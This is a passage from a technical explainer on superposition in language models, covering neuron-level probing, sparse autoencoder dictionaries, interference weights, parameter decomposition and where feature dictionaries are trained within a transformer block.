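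For each compound, the researchers collected up to 2,000 short sequences ending with it, up to 4,000 ending with the first word followed by something else, and up to 4,000 ending with the second word preceded by something else. A probe for "social security" therefore had to distinguish it from pairs like "social media" and "national security". Many individual neurons did this almost perfectly.

A polysemantic neuron can easily pass that test, because the test includes no unrelated phrases. On a much wider sample of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of other phrases. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model was active on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". The text that activates a neuron most strongly can hide this variety. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated that neuron most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

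In the main result, three neurons in one layer each usually responded to "social security" and mostly did not respond to pairs that contained only one of the two words. Each also responded to many unrelated inputs, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed. The researchers believed this was the first example of neuron superposition in a real language model, and they gave similar examples for all 21 compounds from three early layers of Pythia 1B.

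To see how adding activations can help, suppose three independent neurons each output 1 for "social security" and 2 for a random 1% of other phrases. No single neuron can identify "social security", because the other phrases that activate it produce larger outputs. The sum of the three outputs is 3 for "social security" and 2 for a phrase that activates just one neuron, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. Only phrases that activate two or more neurons cause false alarms, and these are about 3 in 10,000 of the other phrases. The theoretical constructions for computing ANDs average over neurons for the same reason.

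### Are there more features than neurons?

The three neurons show that this phrase is spread over several neurons, which also respond to other things. These facts about individual neurons and features don't establish how many features the layer has. Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons per layer, so 21 compounds are far too few to prove that there are more features than neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues consider it evident that models have more features than neurons, given the long tail of phrases and facts that models handle, including the names of people discussed earlier. That comparison applies to the whole model, whereas neuron superposition is a property of one layer, and a model can divide its phrases among layers. Early layers still have to represent many phrases, because later layers need information about multi-token words and common phrases before they can do much else. The first few layers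 of a small model plausibly need more phrase detectors than they have neurons, but the researchers didn't count the detectors in any layer.

To test their second claim, they compared the 50 best individual neurons in a layer for each compound with the 50 best directions in a random basis, which they made by multiplying the neuron activations by a random matrix. The neurons had higher F1 scores. Each compound usually had one to five neurons that scored notably higher than the others, though the rest of the top 50 still scored well.

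This result counts against the features lying at arbitrary angles to the neuron axes. It is less informative about superposition, because individual neurons would also beat random mixtures if every phrase had a dedicated neuron or two. The comparison also doesn't rule out that the phrases are detectable only as a by-product of random weights, because it used mixtures of trained neurons rather than neurons from an untrained layer. That explanation is less likely, though, because three neurons are enough to detect a phrase here, and an untrained layer would normally need a sum over many.

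The evidence would be stronger if a later layer used the sum. The three-neuron result describes what activates the neurons, but not whether the model uses them together. Shi and colleagues grade evidence about features on a scale from a feature's presence in a representation to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe establishes presence, the first level of that scale.

### Large weights and negative biases

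Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a trace of superposition in the weights. In the toy model that stores $n$ mutually exclusive features evenly around a circle, each output unit needs larger input weights and a more negative bias as $n$ grows. Multiplying the length of the weight vector by the bias gives about −0.54 for five features and about −11,400 for a hundred. (The formula printed in the paper for this product is actually the bias alone, but both become more negative as features are added.)

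They calculated the same product for every neuron in all seven models. The values in the early layers differed sharply from those in later layers, so they suggested that the first quarter of MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest. This fits the idea that early layers turn raw tokens into a much larger vocabulary of words and phrases.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the link to neuron superposition is indirect. Their toy model has one output unit for every feature, so it describes bottleneck superposition in the residual stream and the filtering that a layer reading from the stream must do. A layer with one dedicated neuron per phrase could show the same pattern if it reads from a stream with superposition. Even without superposition in the stream, the dedicated neuron $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ needs a negative bias to detect a phrase. The researchers regard the weights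 as suggestive evidence and expect the same filtering to be useful when a layer has fewer neurons than features.

### Neurons that seem to have one meaning

The same study found neurons that appear monosemantic, mostly in the middle layers. These context neurons respond to a property of a whole passage, such as whether it is French text, Go code or a US Patent Office document. One neuron in Pythia 1B was active on the word "return" only when it appeared in Go code, even though many programming languages use the word.

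To check what these neurons do, the researchers ablated them by fixing a neuron's activation at 0 for every token, then measured how the model's loss changed. Ablating a French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model increased the loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed the loss on other languages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one such neuron increased the loss by only 0.2%.

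The effect was therefore about 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has about 43 times as many neurons. The larger model may spread its knowledge of French over more neurons, or any single neuron may simply matter less in a larger network. Two ablations can't distinguish these explanations, and neither explanation would establish whether the neuron has other meanings.

Proving that a neuron has only one meaning is hard because a rare second meaning won't show up in a random sample of text. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, and many code neurons don't activate inside comments. Still, it is plausible that the layer uses both dedicated neurons and superposition. The toy models dedicate dimensions to the most important features and superpose the rarer ones, and French is important because knowing that a text is French helps predict nearly every token in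 it. Context features are also harder to superpose than phrases, because a model has to combine many small pieces of evidence to detect them and several context features can be present at once.

Not every feature that needs many neurons is a candidate for superposition. When the researchers probed for whether a statement was false, small sets of neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until it reached 90% at about 1,024 neurons. They suspected that the probe had picked up a general pattern associated with unexpected text rather than a feature for falsehood.

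### A dictionary for 512 neurons

Probing requires a researcher to choose the features in advance. Later in 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic instead used SAEs to look for features without specifying them first. They studied a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and an MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens. They recorded the neuron activations on 8 billion tokens and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents to reconstruct those activations.

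Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 never activated on 100 million tokens, and another 292 activated less than once per million tokens and behaved unusually. That leaves 3,636 latents, about seven per neuron.

One latent responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron played the same role. The neuron that correlated best with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the latent's direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing the latent at a high value made the model write Arabic characters after a list of numbers.

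The researchers also compared randomly chosen latents with neurons.

| Test | Latents | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median interpretability score from a human rater, out of 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Accuracy at predicting which output tokens a unit favours, where guessing gives 50% | 74% | 58% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in a second model | 0.72 | 0.46 |

The rater was one of the paper's authors but didn't know which units were latents. He scored samples from the whole range of activations, because polysemantic neurons often look monosemantic in their strongest examples alone. For the second test, Claude wrote an explanation of each unit from text that activated it, then used the explanation to guess which tokens the unit made more likely. The second model in the last row differed only in its random seed.

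Replacing the neuron activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP layer provides. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, preserved 94.5%. As a control, the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix of the trained model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of that SAE's latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't sensibly interpret most of the others. So the latents in the trained model reflect something it learned and not just the statistics of the text.

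### What the latents show about the layer

These results are good evidence that sparse directions describe the layer better than individual neurons do. On their own, they don't show that the layer has more than 512 features, because 512 features that weren't aligned with individual neurons would also make the neurons harder to interpret than the directions. The case for superposition depends on the number of latents, which is an uncertain estimate of the number of features for the same reasons as in dictionaries trained on the residual stream.

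For example, the paper's dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for text in base64, a format that encodes data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for base64 that encodes readable text. Larger dictionaries had many more. One of them also had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics or physics.

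This is Olah's coloured-shapes problem again. The layer might represent "the" and "physics" as two features that combine, in which case a latent for "the in physics" is a product of the sparsity penalty. Bricken and colleagues think many of these latents are at least partly real. If the model added separate effects for "the" and for physics, it would make all words that follow "the" and all words common in physics more likely. A separate feature for the combination would let it specifically make the nouns that follow "the" in physics more likely. The argument is reasonable, but the paper doesn't test whether the model does this.

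Neel Nanda's replication on another one-layer model, included in the paper, gives another reason not to equate latents with features. More than half of his SAE's latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of the rare latents were active at once.

The layer may not have computed the features that the SAE found. Its 512 neurons take input from a 128-dimensional residual stream that may already hold many features in superposition, and, as with the earlier example of French text, these features can be recovered from the neurons' activations. The SAE could therefore find more than 512 features even if the layer computed none of them.

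Nanda's replication is consistent with this possibility. He found that 4% of the dictionary directions were mostly a single neuron, 4% involved two to ten neurons, and the other 92% were spread densely over the layer. A feature that passes through the layer from the residual stream should affect many neurons, while a phrase detector like the one for "social security" may involve only a few. But dense directions could also come from neuron superposition that uses many neurons per feature, or from errors in the SAE. The neuron axes still stood out statistically in his model, so the directions weren't random rotations.

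The layer's output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ maps 512 neurons to 128 dimensions, so at least 384 dimensions of neuron space have no effect on the residual stream. The SAE's reconstruction error counts differences in those dimensions as heavily as differences that change the model's prediction. Two latents can therefore have different directions in neuron space but the same effect on the model's output.

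Ablating and steering latents partly addresses this by showing that particular directions change the predictions as expected. The best evidence that the layer also computes many features comes from latents for combinations, such as "the" in a physics text, because combining a token with its context sharply requires a nonlinear step. But the number of these latents is also the hardest to interpret. The layer may well compute more than 512 such combinations, but the SAE results don't establish this.

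### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have extended some of these findings to newer models, although several of them measure polysemanticity, not superposition. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a neuron in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, whose activating text falls into several well-separated groups of meanings. Polysemantic neurons are therefore not limited to Pythia or small Anthropic models. But the layer could contain that neuron even if it had fewer features than neurons.

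Scores for polysemanticity can also be misleading. A score may treat a neuron as polysemantic because it responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money, although the neuron may simply detect the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters and reports that, for neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the activating pairs of ambiguous inputs shared a word form and did not express truly different concepts. In each layer of GPT-2, 18% to 32% of the active SAE latents also failed to separate different senses of a word, and making the dictionary four times larger barely changed this.

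In theory, a deep network that computes in superposition through many layers needs error correction. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found signs of error correction in large language models by perturbing their activations, and it appears to be specific to individual features. But a model with one neuron per feature would also benefit from error correction, because it still has to clean up interference from the residual stream.

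Training a narrow MLP to imitate another gives a more controlled test, because the original's neurons serve as a known list of features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a narrow MLP with 2,560 neurons had close matches in its weights for 9% of the original neurons and represented about 7% more without such matches. This suggests that trained neurons can represent features jointly, but the evidence comes from an imitation of a layer, not the original layer.

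The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It cites evidence that polysemantic neurons are common, that many learned directions have clearer meanings than neurons, and that some of those directions affect the model's behaviour. But a layer with fewer features than neurons could also produce all three if its features did not align with individual neurons.

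## Why does each kind ask for a different explanation of the model?

To explain a feature that the residual stream stores, a researcher mainly has to find its direction, because the stream only adds features together. For a feature that an MLP layer computes, the researcher also has to work out how the neurons combine it with other features, because its effect on the neurons depends on which others are present.

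### Finding directions in the stream

Looking at the residual stream one coordinate at a time doesn't reveal its features. If 50 features are present in random directions, each one changes a typical coordinate slightly, so the coordinate's value is a mixture in which no single feature stands out.

The outlier coordinates of trained transformers are a partial exception. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues tested for them with kurtosis, which measures how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. If features have random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The trained model's kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied a random rotation to the same activations. They also trained a model in which every layer read and wrote through a different rotation. Extreme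 values almost disappeared in this model, even from the coordinates in which each layer computes, which suggests that the layers create the outliers together by sharing a basis.

The researchers suspected that the training algorithm Adam caused the outliers, but they didn't test this directly. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice on simple children's stories. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value. With stochastic gradient descent, which treats all rotations of the axes alike, it stayed near the normal value, although training took roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers, at least in a model of this size.

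Caples and Neuhaus also mention early signs that the directions learned by SAEs align with outlier coordinates, so these coordinates may be worth inspecting. But outlier coordinates made up only 2% to 5% of the stream in a typical layer of the 2023 model, and a coordinate with large values doesn't necessarily have a single meaning.

A researcher who knows a feature's direction $w_A$ can calculate what the feature contributes. Raising its strength by 1 adds $w_A$ to the stream, whatever else the stream contains. This adds $r \cdot w_A$ to the input of a neuron with input weights $r$, and $u \cdot w_A$ to the score of a token with unembedding row $u$ if the feature is still in the stream at the end. These amounts are inexact because normalization rescales the whole vector, so a strong feature shrinks the effect of the others. By calculating these products for every pair of features, a researcher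 could in principle draw a wiring diagram of the whole model.

### Interference weights

Many of the connections in such a diagram would serve no purpose. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) use the term "interference weights" for connections that exist only because features overlap. They had seen signs of these weights in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, where a latent found in the MLP layer affects the next-token scores in three steps.

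1. The latent's dictionary direction $d_i$ describes how much it contributes to each of the 512 neurons.
2. The matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ turns this pattern into a vector of 128 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream.
3. The unembedding takes the dot product of that vector with each token's row $u_t$, which gives the change in the token's score.

Leaving out the final normalization, the weight from latent $i$ to token $t$ is

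$$U_{ti} = u_t \cdot W_{\text{out}}\, d_i$$

Thousands of latents share 512 neurons in the first step and only 128 dimensions in the second, so their effects on the scores can't be independent. For example, a latent for Arabic script should raise the scores of Arabic characters, but its 128-number vector will almost inevitably overlap with the rows of many unrelated tokens. If the latent's weight to the token "recipe" is 0.05, then activating it at strength 10 raises the score of "recipe" by 0.5, which multiplies that token's probability by at most 1.65. If that probability was one in a million, the error barely affects the loss, so training does little to remove it.

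The pentagon from the toy model of storage also has interference weights. Each feature's weight to its own reading is 1.447, which is a real weight because the network's task is to recover the feature. Of its weights to the other four readings, which are unrelated to it, two are 0.447 and two are −1.171. A researcher who ranked these weights by magnitude would place −1.171 close to the real ones.

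Olah and colleagues trained a larger version with 100 features in 20 dimensions. An ideal network would have 100 real weights, one from each feature to its own output, but the trained network has 10,000. If every direction had length 1, the other 9,900, the interference weights, would have a typical size of at least 0.2, by the lower bound on overlaps given earlier. When they trained a second network with a different random seed, the real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in the two networks were unrelated. Josh Batson at Anthropic had found a similar pattern when he compared a feature's weights to the output tokens in two one-layer language models. His finding is the main reason to think that the toy result carries over to language models.

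Interference weights have two precise definitions. One compares each weight with its ideal value, roughly the value it would have if the model had room for every feature. The other removes a single weight and measures the change in loss. The two definitions can give different results because a network in superposition may make a useful weight smaller than its ideal value. The difference is then interference under the first definition, even though removing the weight would raise the loss.

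Both tests take too much compute for a large model. Anthropic trains some dictionaries with tens of millions of features, and even 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections. A simple rule such as discarding small weights takes little compute but doesn't work well, because small real weights and large interference weights overlap in size. Bricken and colleagues' base64 latent has this overlap, and Olah and colleagues reproduced it in a toy network that has to compute random sparse connections among 128 features using 16 dimensions.

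The researchers tried ranking weights by size, by average effect, by average effect on important targets and by how often they have an effect. These shortcuts looked much better when judged by how much of the loss reduction the selected weights accounted for than by the fraction of real weights they found. The researchers call all of this preliminary and ask readers to treat it with low confidence.

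They also aren't sure that researchers should discard interference weights. These are real connections in the model, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Interference weights may be mostly noise when the question is what training has led a model to do, but they may matter when the question is how it could go wrong on strange inputs. Explaining one output at a time avoids much of the problem, because an inactive feature has no effect through any of its weights. Olah and colleagues say this was the main reason Anthropic turned to studying individual outputs.

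### Why a list of features doesn't explain a neuron

Interference complicates the explanation of features stored in the residual stream, but their effects still add up, unlike those of features that share a neuron. Suppose a ReLU neuron has an input weight of 1 for feature A, an input weight of 0.6 for feature B, and a bias of −0.5. If each feature has a value of 1 when active, the neuron outputs 0.5 for A alone and 0.1 for B alone, but 1.1 for both together, which is more than the sum of 0.6.

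| Features present | Input plus bias | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.5 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Adding B raises the output by 0.1 if A is absent and by 0.6 if A is present. B adds 0.6 to the neuron's input in both cases, but without A most of it goes toward overcoming the negative bias. B's effect on the output therefore depends on whether A is present, and a neuron that reads ten such features has 1,024 combinations to consider.

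A dictionary trained on the neurons' activations can reproduce this table without explaining how the neuron produces it. Suppose an SAE learns one latent for A, one for B and one for the two together, which contribute 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5 to this neuron. These contributions add up to the correct value in all four rows. But the same three latents would also fit a second neuron with no bias and input weights of 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.5 for C, a feature that an earlier layer computes and that is present whenever A and B both are.

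The two neurons give the same outputs on all four inputs, but only the original neuron detects the combination. The second passes on a combination that an earlier layer detected. A researcher could tell them apart by removing A from the stream when both features are present, while leaving C unchanged. The original neuron's output then falls to 0.1, while the second neuron's falls only to 0.6 because of C. When A is present alone at half strength, the original neuron is silent and the second outputs 0.25.

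To explain what an MLP layer does with a feature, a researcher needs to know the weights, the biases and which other features are likely to be present. This is difficult even without superposition, and it becomes harder when the layer computes more features than it has neurons, because each neuron then combines several unrelated features and each feature depends on several neurons.

### Does only the update need explaining?

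Soon after *Towards Monosemanticity* came out, a commenter on its forum announcement questioned the decision to train on neuron activations. An MLP layer affects the rest of the network only through the update it adds to the residual stream, so later layers can't use anything the neurons represent that doesn't reach that update. The commenter argued that understanding the update is therefore enough to understand what the layer does, and that the activations are an implementation detail.

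The argument could also explain some oddly narrow latents, such as one that responds to "the" in materials science papers. This latent raises the scores of words like "magnetic", "coupling" and "scattering", so it may mark the places where the layer needs to make those words more likely. The model's training data included many physics papers, where "the" often comes before these words.

The commenter was right that later layers can't use anything outside the update. An SAE trained on this model's neurons uses part of its capacity to represent differences that $W_{\text{out}}$ discards. For learning what later layers receive, the update is the better target.

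The two neurons above show where the argument falls short. If both write to the stream through the same output column, they produce identical updates on all four inputs, so a dictionary trained on the updates would be the same for both. Yet their updates differ once A is removed. To predict the update on unfamiliar inputs, or after a change to the model, a researcher needs the rule that turns the layer's input into its update. The commenter's argument doesn't require individual neurons to have meanings, and the rule needn't refer to individual neurons either. But it has to start from the layer's input, as transcoders do when they predict the update.

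Looking only at the update can also hide neuron superposition, as in the earlier example of a layer that detects 100,000 phrases but writes only 2,000 topics to the stream.

The commenter conceded that the choice of neurons can affect how the network learns. They also expected the view of latents as changes to token scores to break down in deeper models. In a one-layer model, the MLP's update changes the scores directly, but in a deep model most MLP layers also affect them through later layers.

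### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* proposed the method and introduced the toy network in the compressed-computation dispute. Braun and colleagues wanted to write a network's weights as a sum of components, each as simple as possible, so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method took a lot of compute. The researcher also had to choose in advance how many components to use per input, and the results were sensitive to that choice.

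*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents $u_c v_c^T$, each of which reads from the direction $v_c$ and writes the pattern $u_c$ when the input has a component along $v_c$. In the neuron example, one subcomponent of $W_{\text{in}}$ reads A and gives the neuron a weight of 1, and another reads B and gives it a weight of 0.6. The method doesn't split the biases, so the −0.5 applies to every input. These numbers account for all four rows of the table and for the effect of removing A. They also distinguish the neuron from the second one, which would need a subcomponent that reads C. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the subcomponents can read features that overlap in the stream.

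Training has to find the subcomponents and work out which ones each input needs. For every subcomponent, a small extra network estimates a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then runs the model with altered weights:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^T, \qquad m_c \text{ drawn at random between } g_c \text{ and } 1$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training rewards outputs that match the original model's, penalizes high importances and requires the subcomponents to add up to the original weights.

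The random amounts matter because deleting every unneeded subcomponent would be too easy a test. Suppose two subcomponents cancel each other's effects on the output. Deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one does, so the model is using both. Random masking usually shrinks them by different amounts, which changes the output, so the method has to mark both as important.

### Toy models with known answers

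The method worked well on networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. On a network that stores five features in two dimensions, like the pentagon, it could use up to 20 subcomponents. Five of them each matched one feature's column of weights, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The five subcomponents' lengths were within about 1% of the columns' lengths, compared with about 10% for the earlier method.

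The researchers then inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, between the step that stores the features and the step that reads them. As a dictionary grew, it could keep splitting the inserted step into narrower latents. Parameter decomposition split the matrix into two subcomponents, the fewest that can add up to a two-dimensional identity matrix.

The result for the network with 50 neurons and 100 features is harder to interpret. The method split the input matrix into 100 subcomponents, each using the same neurons that the original network used for one feature. It treated the output matrix as a single mechanism of rank 50, which the earlier method had split into about 100 pieces. But the number of pieces also depended on how strongly training penalized importance. If the penalty was too weak, a feature needed several subcomponents of the input matrix, and if it was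 too strong, the output matrix split into about 100. The researchers could choose a setting that gave sensible results because they knew what kind of answer they expected, but nobody has such expectations for a language model.

This result also isn't evidence of neuron superposition, because Bhagat and colleagues found mixing in the residual connection. The 100 subcomponents accurately describe how the input matrix connects features to neurons, regardless of what the layer achieves with those connections.

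### Language models

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied a version of the method to GPT-2 small, using one sentence about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. The two sentences needed 96 subcomponents in total. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the subcomponents for either name in the original model greatly reduced the probability of the correct sport in that sentence, with little effect on the other. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete.

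Two sentences are too few to explain a model. Most of its weights have no role in either sentence, so training can build a new, smaller circuit from those weights instead of finding the circuit the model uses. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the model stores the fact in the weights they changed. They note that other researchers have edited facts in places where the model didn't store them.

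In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), led by the interpretability company Goodfire, trained a small transformer language model with four layers, 67 million parameters and a d_model of 768. They then split all its weight matrices except the embedding and unembedding into subcomponents. They replaced some of the random masking with an adversarial search for the combination of removals that does the most damage. To discourage merging separate mechanisms, they also penalized subcomponents used on many inputs.

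About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. The researchers measured how well the model predicts text with different sets of subcomponents, and calculated how much of its training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
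| Unneeded subcomponents shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The subcomponents that the method considers necessary therefore reproduce a much less trained version of the model. The adversarial search shows another weakness. After 20 steps, the outputs differed from the original model's by 0.83 on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. After 160 steps, the difference was 25, so the predictions had little in common. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a faithful decomposition should resist every possible attack, but this still leaves doubt about whether the weights the method treats as unneeded really are.

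The number of subcomponents in use didn't depend on how many the researchers allowed. They repeated the decomposition with between half and four times the original capacity, and each run used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents at least once per million tokens. The transcoders they trained for comparison used more latents as their dictionaries grew. A stable count is an improvement on dictionaries, although the toy results suggest that the count would change with the strength of the penalties.

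The subcomponents also seem to have specific roles. For example, two in the second attention layer together make several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing one of the two greatly reduced that attention. The researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

A subcomponent isn't the same as a computed feature, so a layer with fewer subcomponents than neurons doesn't necessarily have neurons to spare. In the model's second layer, 848 subcomponents were in use, and 386 of them belonged to attention, which leaves 462 for the two MLP matrices. That layer has 3,072 neurons. But in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, an input matrix with one subcomponent for each of 1,000 features is enough to compute 499,500 ANDs, because the neurons form the combinations. The decomposition gives the parts that go into the computation, and a researcher still has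 to work out what the neurons compute from them.

Finding the right parts may be harder than the method assumes. Olah and colleagues doubt that the mechanisms of a network in superposition always add up to its weights. In their example, a network has to double two features but has only one dimension for them. If it stores the features in opposite directions, a single weight of 2 doubles both. Treating the doublings as separate mechanisms would give each a weight of 2, so they would add up to 4 instead of the actual 2. One could call the shared weight a single mechanism, but this becomes less natural when features share only part of their weights. Bushnaq and colleagues saw hints of something similar in their decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming activation pointed along the direction they read or against it.

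## At which points of a model are feature dictionaries trained, and why?

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at one of four points in a transformer block: the residual stream, the MLP neurons, the update that the MLP layer writes to the stream, or the output of the attention layer. An SAE can only find directions in the vectors it is trained on, so the choice of point determines which kind of superposition researchers can study with it.

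### Four places in one block

An SAE trained on the residual stream addresses bottleneck superposition. In Pythia 6.9B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and no privileged basis. The SAE's latents represent information from any earlier layer that is available to later layers at that point. They don't show which layer computed the information or whether any later layer uses it.

The encoder of a residual stream SAE works much like the MLP layer that reads the stream. Bricken and colleagues gave this resemblance as a reason for using SAEs, because they worried that stronger dictionary learning methods could recover features that the model cannot access.

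The neurons of one MLP layer form a vector of 16,384 numbers with a privileged basis. Of the four SAEs, only the one trained on this vector can provide direct evidence about neuron superposition. Each latent is a pattern of activity over neurons, so a researcher can check how many neurons it involves and whether any single neuron represents the same feature. The latent doesn't show whether the layer computed the feature or received it from the residual stream, and it may describe a pattern that the linear map $W_{\text{out}}$ discards.

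The MLP output is what remains after that linear map, and it has 4,096 numbers again:

$$W_{\text{out}}\,a + b_{\text{out}} = a_1 c_1 + a_2 c_2 + \dots + a_{16{,}384}\, c_{16{,}384} + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $c_j$ is its column of $W_{\text{out}}$. An SAE trained on this vector does not have access to individual neuron activations, because many patterns of activity produce the same output. For example, if two neurons have the same column, activations of 1 and 0 give the same result as 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5. At least 12,288 of the 16,384 dimensions of neuron space have no effect on the output. The output also has no privileged basis.

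The sum above has the same form as a sum of features in the stream. If every neuron had one meaning and only a few were active on each token, an SAE with 16,384 latents could learn one latent for each neuron's column. The dictionary would then have four latents per dimension even without neuron superposition in the layer. An SAE on the MLP output therefore addresses bottleneck superposition within the layer's update. Each of its latents represents something this layer adds to the stream, which a latent from an SAE on the stream can't establish. It doesn't show how the neurons produced that addition.

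Attention layers have no neurons. Each head collects value vectors from other positions, and a matrix $W_O$ turns the results from all the heads into an update to the stream. Pythia 6.9B has 32 heads with 128 numbers each, so the concatenated head results and the update both have 4,096 numbers. Before $W_O$, the division into heads is privileged, but the axes within a head are not, because $W_O$ can undo any rotation of a head's 128 numbers. A latent in an SAE trained there represents information that the heads have moved to this position, and its direction shows how much each head contributes. After $W_O$, the heads' contributions are mixed together, as the neurons' contributions are in the MLP output. An SAE trained at either point doesn't explain why the heads attended to the positions they did, since that depends on their queries and keys.

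In attention layers, superposition can mean that features are compressed into the short value vectors or that a feature is spread over several heads. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes the second kind as probably common and as an unsolved problem.

| Place | Length in Pythia 6.9B | Privileged basis | Superposition it addresses | What a latent represents | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
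| Residual stream | 4,096 | No | Bottleneck | Information available to later layers | Which layer computed it |
| MLP neurons | 16,384 | Yes | Neuron | A pattern of neuron activity | Whether the layer computed it or received it |
| MLP output | 4,096 | No | Bottleneck, in one layer's update | Something the layer adds to the stream | Which neurons produced it |
| Attention output before $W_O$ | 4,096 | Only the division into heads | Compressed values and features spread over heads | Information the heads moved here | Why the heads attended where they did |

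### Why Anthropic started with neurons and moved to the stream

Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionary on the activations of MLP neurons because they saw no way to explain the model without interpreting them. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues had described a one-layer transformer without an MLP layer by multiplying its matrices together, so they didn't need to interpret its hidden vectors. A nonlinearity blocks this approach, so it fails once the model has even a single MLP layer. Bricken and colleagues also expected the layer to use superposition to do more nonlinear computation than its number of neurons would suggest. They noted that the same decomposition could apply to the residual stream or to the keys, queries and outputs of attention heads.

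The width of the MLP layer also wasn't an obstacle in the one-layer model, because a dictionary of 4,096 latents on its 512 neurons has only about 4.2 million weights.

The Anthropic team switched to the residual stream for Claude 3 Sonnet, partly to save compute and partly because they expected the stream to be less affected by what they call cross-layer superposition. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there.

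### Features spread over several layers

Cross-layer superposition occurs when a single feature is spread over neurons in several layers. Training puts little pressure on a feature to stay in one layer, because all the layers add to the same residual stream. If the model needs a "French" direction at strength 1, layer 10 can write 0.5 of it, layer 11 can write 0.3 and layer 12 can write 0.2. An SAE trained on any one of these MLP layers captures only part of the feature, but the residual stream after layer 12 contains all of it.

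Features can also be spread across layers, which hides them more thoroughly. Suppose the two neurons from the earlier example, which together detected three phrases, sit in different layers. The layer 10 neuron responds to "social security" and "prime factors" and writes a direction $u$, while the layer 11 neuron responds to "social security" and "credit card" and writes a direction $v$ orthogonal to $u$. If no other neurons distinguish these phrases, an SAE on layer 10's MLP can't separate the two phrases its neuron responds to, however many latents it has. After layer 11, the residual stream holds a different vector for each phrase ($u + v$ for "social security", $u$ for "prime factors" and $v$ for "credit card"), so an SAE trained there can pick out all three.

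Neither layer on its own computes more features than it has neurons, so a researcher who looks for neuron superposition one layer at a time would miss it. The residual stream SAE finds the three phrases, but its latents don't show that the neurons computed them jointly.

Training on the residual stream only partly solves the problem. An SAE trained between layers 10 and 11 would still receive $u$ for both "social security" and "prime factors", because the neuron that separates them hasn't run yet. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge this limitation and expect that features partly represented by later layers will remain impossible to interpret properly. They hypothesized that cross-layer superposition is common in large models but did not measure it.

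### What a dictionary costs

An SAE with $N$ latents on vectors of length $d$ has $N \times d$ weights in its encoder and the same number in its decoder, or $2Nd$ in total, ignoring biases. With 65,536 latents, this comes to

$$2 \times 65{,}536 \times 4{,}096 \approx 0.54 \text{ billion}$$

for the residual stream of Pythia 6.9B, and

$$2 \times 65{,}536 \times 16{,}384 \approx 2.15 \text{ billion}$$

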